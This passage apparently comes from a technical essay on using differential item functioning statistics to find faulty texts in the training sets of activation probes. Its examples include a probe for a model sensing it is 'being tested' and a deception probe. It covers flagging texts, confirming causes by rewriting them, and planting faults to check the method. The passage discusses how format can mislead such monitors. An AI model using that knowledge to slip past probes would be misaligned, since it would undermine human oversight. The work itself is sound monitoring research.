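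Precision also depends on how common flaws are. About 30 of the first 100 questions in GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, were flawed, nearly all because of grading. If the rest are similar, about 15 of 50 randomly chosen questions would be flawed.

These statistics don't measure DIF, because they neither compare groups nor match respondents on ability. If a question's answer key is wrong, strong models lose marks more often than weak ones, so the question's correlations are negative. But equally strong models from two families may lose marks equally often, and the question then has no DIF. A text's template may also raise its log odds of firing by 1 in only one family. The text then has DIF, but its chance of firing still rises with θ in both families, so its correlations can look normal.

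One reason the 84 percent figure may not carry over to format in activations is that a wrong answer key reverses the relation between ability and success, while a format often just shifts the score. When many texts share the format, the statistics can flag the wrong texts. Suppose eight of ten ordinary requests have four options and two are plain. Each model's probe has a general tendency to fire and a separate sensitivity to the layout. If these two quantities and the noise are independent and each has a variance of 1, the scores correlate as follows.

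| Pair of texts | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two with four options | 0.67 |
| Two plain | 0.50 |
| One of each | 0.41 |

A four-option text has an average correlation of 0.61 with the other nine texts, and a plain one has 0.42. The method would send the two plain texts to the experts first because, as with contaminated anchors, each text is judged against the majority.

Truong and colleagues acknowledge related problems, showing that valid questions can correlate negatively with each other if a benchmark measures several abilities, and that the average correlation can be high even when it does.

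The statistics can detect a fault in a prompt's style if it reverses the ranking of models. One prompt in a safety benchmark used heavy slang to ask for a character who was a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". Models that wrote about literal birds scored better than those that understood the word to mean a woman. An expert could see this fault by reading the prompt and the answers. But reading a probe text can't show whether its four lettered options have shifted an activation, so confirming that a flagged text is faulty requires new scores.

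### Confirming the cause

*Evaluating Hypotheses About Differential Item Functioning* (Schmitt, Holland and Dorans, 1992) recommends that exam researchers use existing test data to form hypotheses about the causes of differential item functioning (DIF), then test them in randomised studies with specially written questions. A probe builder can similarly form a hypothesis about why a text was flagged, then test it by editing the text.

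The new scores should come from models or resampled probes that weren't used to flag the texts, because the most extreme estimates tend to be exaggerated. Suppose the texts' true shifts and the estimation errors are both normally distributed around zero, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. A text with an estimated shift of 0.3 would have an expected true shift of 0.15.

**Rewriting only the format.** The analyst rewrites the flagged text in the other format without changing its meaning, then scores both versions. But a language model asked to change one feature usually changes others too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied this problem with reward models, which score the quality of a language model's answers. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite film reviews that began with a vowel so that they no longer did, and to change nothing else. GPT-4o also corrected typos. One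 review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, though its first letter should have made no difference.

Their remedy is to rewrite the text twice. When GPT-4o rewrote the corrected review to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, because neither contains the typos. For the exam version of the bread request, the scores might be:

| Version | Score |
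|---|---|
| Original, four options | −0.15 |
| Rewritten as a chat message | −0.50 |
| Rewritten again with four options | −0.25 |

The shift is 0.35 between the original and the chat message, but 0.25 between the two rewrites. The other 0.10 comes from something in the original that the first rewrite removed and the second didn't restore, such as a stray instruction.

Reber and colleagues prove that this method gives the right average effect under two assumptions. The unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewriting, and they must add to the score independently of everything else. Devbunova's early rewrites would have violated the first assumption, since a model can fill in an answer only when it adds the options. The proof covers averages over many texts, so for a single text the analyst should average several pairs of rewrites. Extra rewrites are cheap, since Reber and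 colleagues spent about $60 on both rewrites of 25,000 film reviews.

The analyst should also rewrite some unflagged texts with the same label in the same way, to see how much an ordinary text shifts. Readers who don't know which texts were flagged should then judge whether each rewrite expresses the concept as strongly as the original. If they think the four-option version is more test-like, the shift may be benign.

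Next, the analyst keeps the format but changes the concept, and therefore the label, as in a contrast set. For example, the four-option bread request becomes a test if the writer says in the opening line that they are comparing chatbots. The probe's score should rise about as much as it does when other texts are changed in the same way. Together, this result and the previous one narrow down the cause.

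| Effect of format | Effect of concept | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Normal | The probe detects the concept, but the format shifts the score |
| Large | Small | The probe mostly follows format on this text |
| Small | Normal | The flag was a false alarm, or another feature caused it |
| Small | Small | The probe doesn't recognise this form of the concept, or the edit was too weak |

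**Retraining the probe without the text** tests whether the text damaged it during training. The rewrites can't test this because they only show how a finished probe treats a text. The analyst scores the retrained probe on a crossed set, in which each format occurs with each label. The analyst should measure the score gap between formats within each label, because AUROC can miss a constant shift.

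Removing one of the 200 texts in a class rarely changes the direction enough to notice. Removing all the texts with the same confirmed fault at once, and comparing the result with removing random groups of the same size and label, is more informative.

Removing faulty texts can make the probe worse. In the earlier set of 200 tests and 200 requests, where only ten requests had four options, the difference of means was c − 0.05f and the layout added 0.25 to a score. Without those ten requests, the direction is c and the layout adds 0.30. The requests had reduced the probe's sensitivity to layout because they had four options but weren't tests. If the ten texts had been tests instead, the direction would have been c + 0.05f, and removing them would have lowered the layout's effect from 0.35 to 0.30. An effect of 0.30 remains in both cases because c and f overlap.

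### Deletion or rewriting

Deleting flagged texts can also narrow the concept. Suppose a deception probe catches 95 percent of the lies in the earlier set and 60 percent of the omissions, or 91.5 percent of the deceptive texts overall. If the analyst deletes the ten omissions, the overall figure rises to 95 percent, though the probe hasn't changed. If the analyst also deletes the omissions from the training set, the next probe may catch even fewer of them, and the cleaned test set won't show the decline. Truong and colleagues similarly warn that choosing questions for their high correlations can leave a test with redundant items and a narrower subject.

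Zheng and Yang reranked models using only the half of each benchmark's questions with the lowest DIF, meaning the smallest differences between model families, while preserving the mix of topics and difficulty. The overall rankings hardly changed, with correlations of 0.900 to 0.948 between the full and reduced versions. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31 to 47 percent of pairs of models from different families with scores within one percentage point of each other changed order. That was 17 to 29 percentage points more than with random halves. The fifth benchmark showed no such excess.

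Removing questions based on their DIF therefore changed what four of the benchmarks measured, even with topic and difficulty held constant. The results don't show that the reduced versions were better, and Zheng and Yang say that low DIF doesn't justify removing the other questions.

Deleting flagged texts can also remove much of a dataset. In Dhar and colleagues' mathematics set, removing every flagged problem would shrink the set for each language by more than a third on average. A set meant to work in all the languages would shrink even more, unless the same problems were flagged in every language.

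Rewriting a text keeps its content and the part of the concept it covers, so it is usually the better choice when format is the confirmed cause. But it can introduce a new cue. If 20 flagged texts are all ordinary requests and a language model rewrites only those, its tidy phrasing will appear mainly in that class. The analyst should have the same model rewrite a similar number of texts from the other class, the tests, or rewrite every text. Rewriting every four-option request as a chat message would also remove the ordinary requests that look like multiple-choice tests, which are needed to separate the effect of layout from that of the label. It may therefore be better to keep both versions of each request and add tests in both formats.

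Some texts can't be repaired. Truong and colleagues found an econometrics question that asked about "an identical situation to that of question 21", but the benchmark didn't include question 21. The builder may as well remove a probe text that depends on missing material, since no one can tell what concept it expresses. The builder should keep texts with benign DIF and add more examples of the same kind so that they are no longer rare.

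### Planted faults

To test a flagging method, an analyst can plant faults and count how many it finds. In a similar test, Reber and colleagues took reviews that began with a vowel and put typos into a growing share of their words. They knew that the first letter's true effect should stay near zero. As the typos increased, the estimate from a single rewrite drifted further from zero, while the estimate from two rewrites stayed close to it.

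For probe texts, the analyst could start with 400 plain texts that readers have checked, choose some at random and put them into a template. A second analyst, who doesn't know which ones were chosen, would then compare every text with a plain rewrite and flag those whose scores change. The table shows the expected results if the method finds 80 percent of the templated texts and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others.

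| Share planted | Planted texts | Found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 3.2 | 19.8 | 14% |
| 5% | 20 | 16 | 19 | 46% |
| 25% | 100 | 80 | 15 | 84% |

The same method has a precision of 14 percent or 84 percent depending on how common the faults are, so its precision on one dataset is weak evidence of its precision on another. The share of planted texts it finds is easier to compare across datasets, but that share may fall when faults are common if the method sets its zero point from the texts themselves. The analyst should therefore test several fault rates, including some above 50 percent.

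Each rate also needs several random draws. If 16 of 20 planted texts are found, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent, and four planted texts give almost no information. Some draws should spread the template evenly across the labels. Others should put it in only one class, which partly confounds format with concept if the probe is retrained on the altered set.

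Planting a template doesn't guarantee that it affects the probe. If the probe ignores the template, the method is right not to flag those texts. To plant a shift of known size, the analyst can change the activation h directly:

h′ = h + δw/|w|².

This adds exactly δ to the probe's score, because w·w = |w|². The analyst can repeat the test with δ at 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 to find the smallest shift that the statistics reliably detect. This version doesn't test the rewriting, so it can only supplement the planted templates.

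The set should also include decoys, which are unusual but valid examples of the concept. For "being tested", these could be casual messages in which someone mentions comparing chatbots. A method that flags most of the planted templates and most of the decoys can find unusual texts but can't separate adverse from benign DIF. The analyst can then apply the rewriting checks to everything flagged and count how many decoys the checks clear and how many planted faults they wrongly clear.
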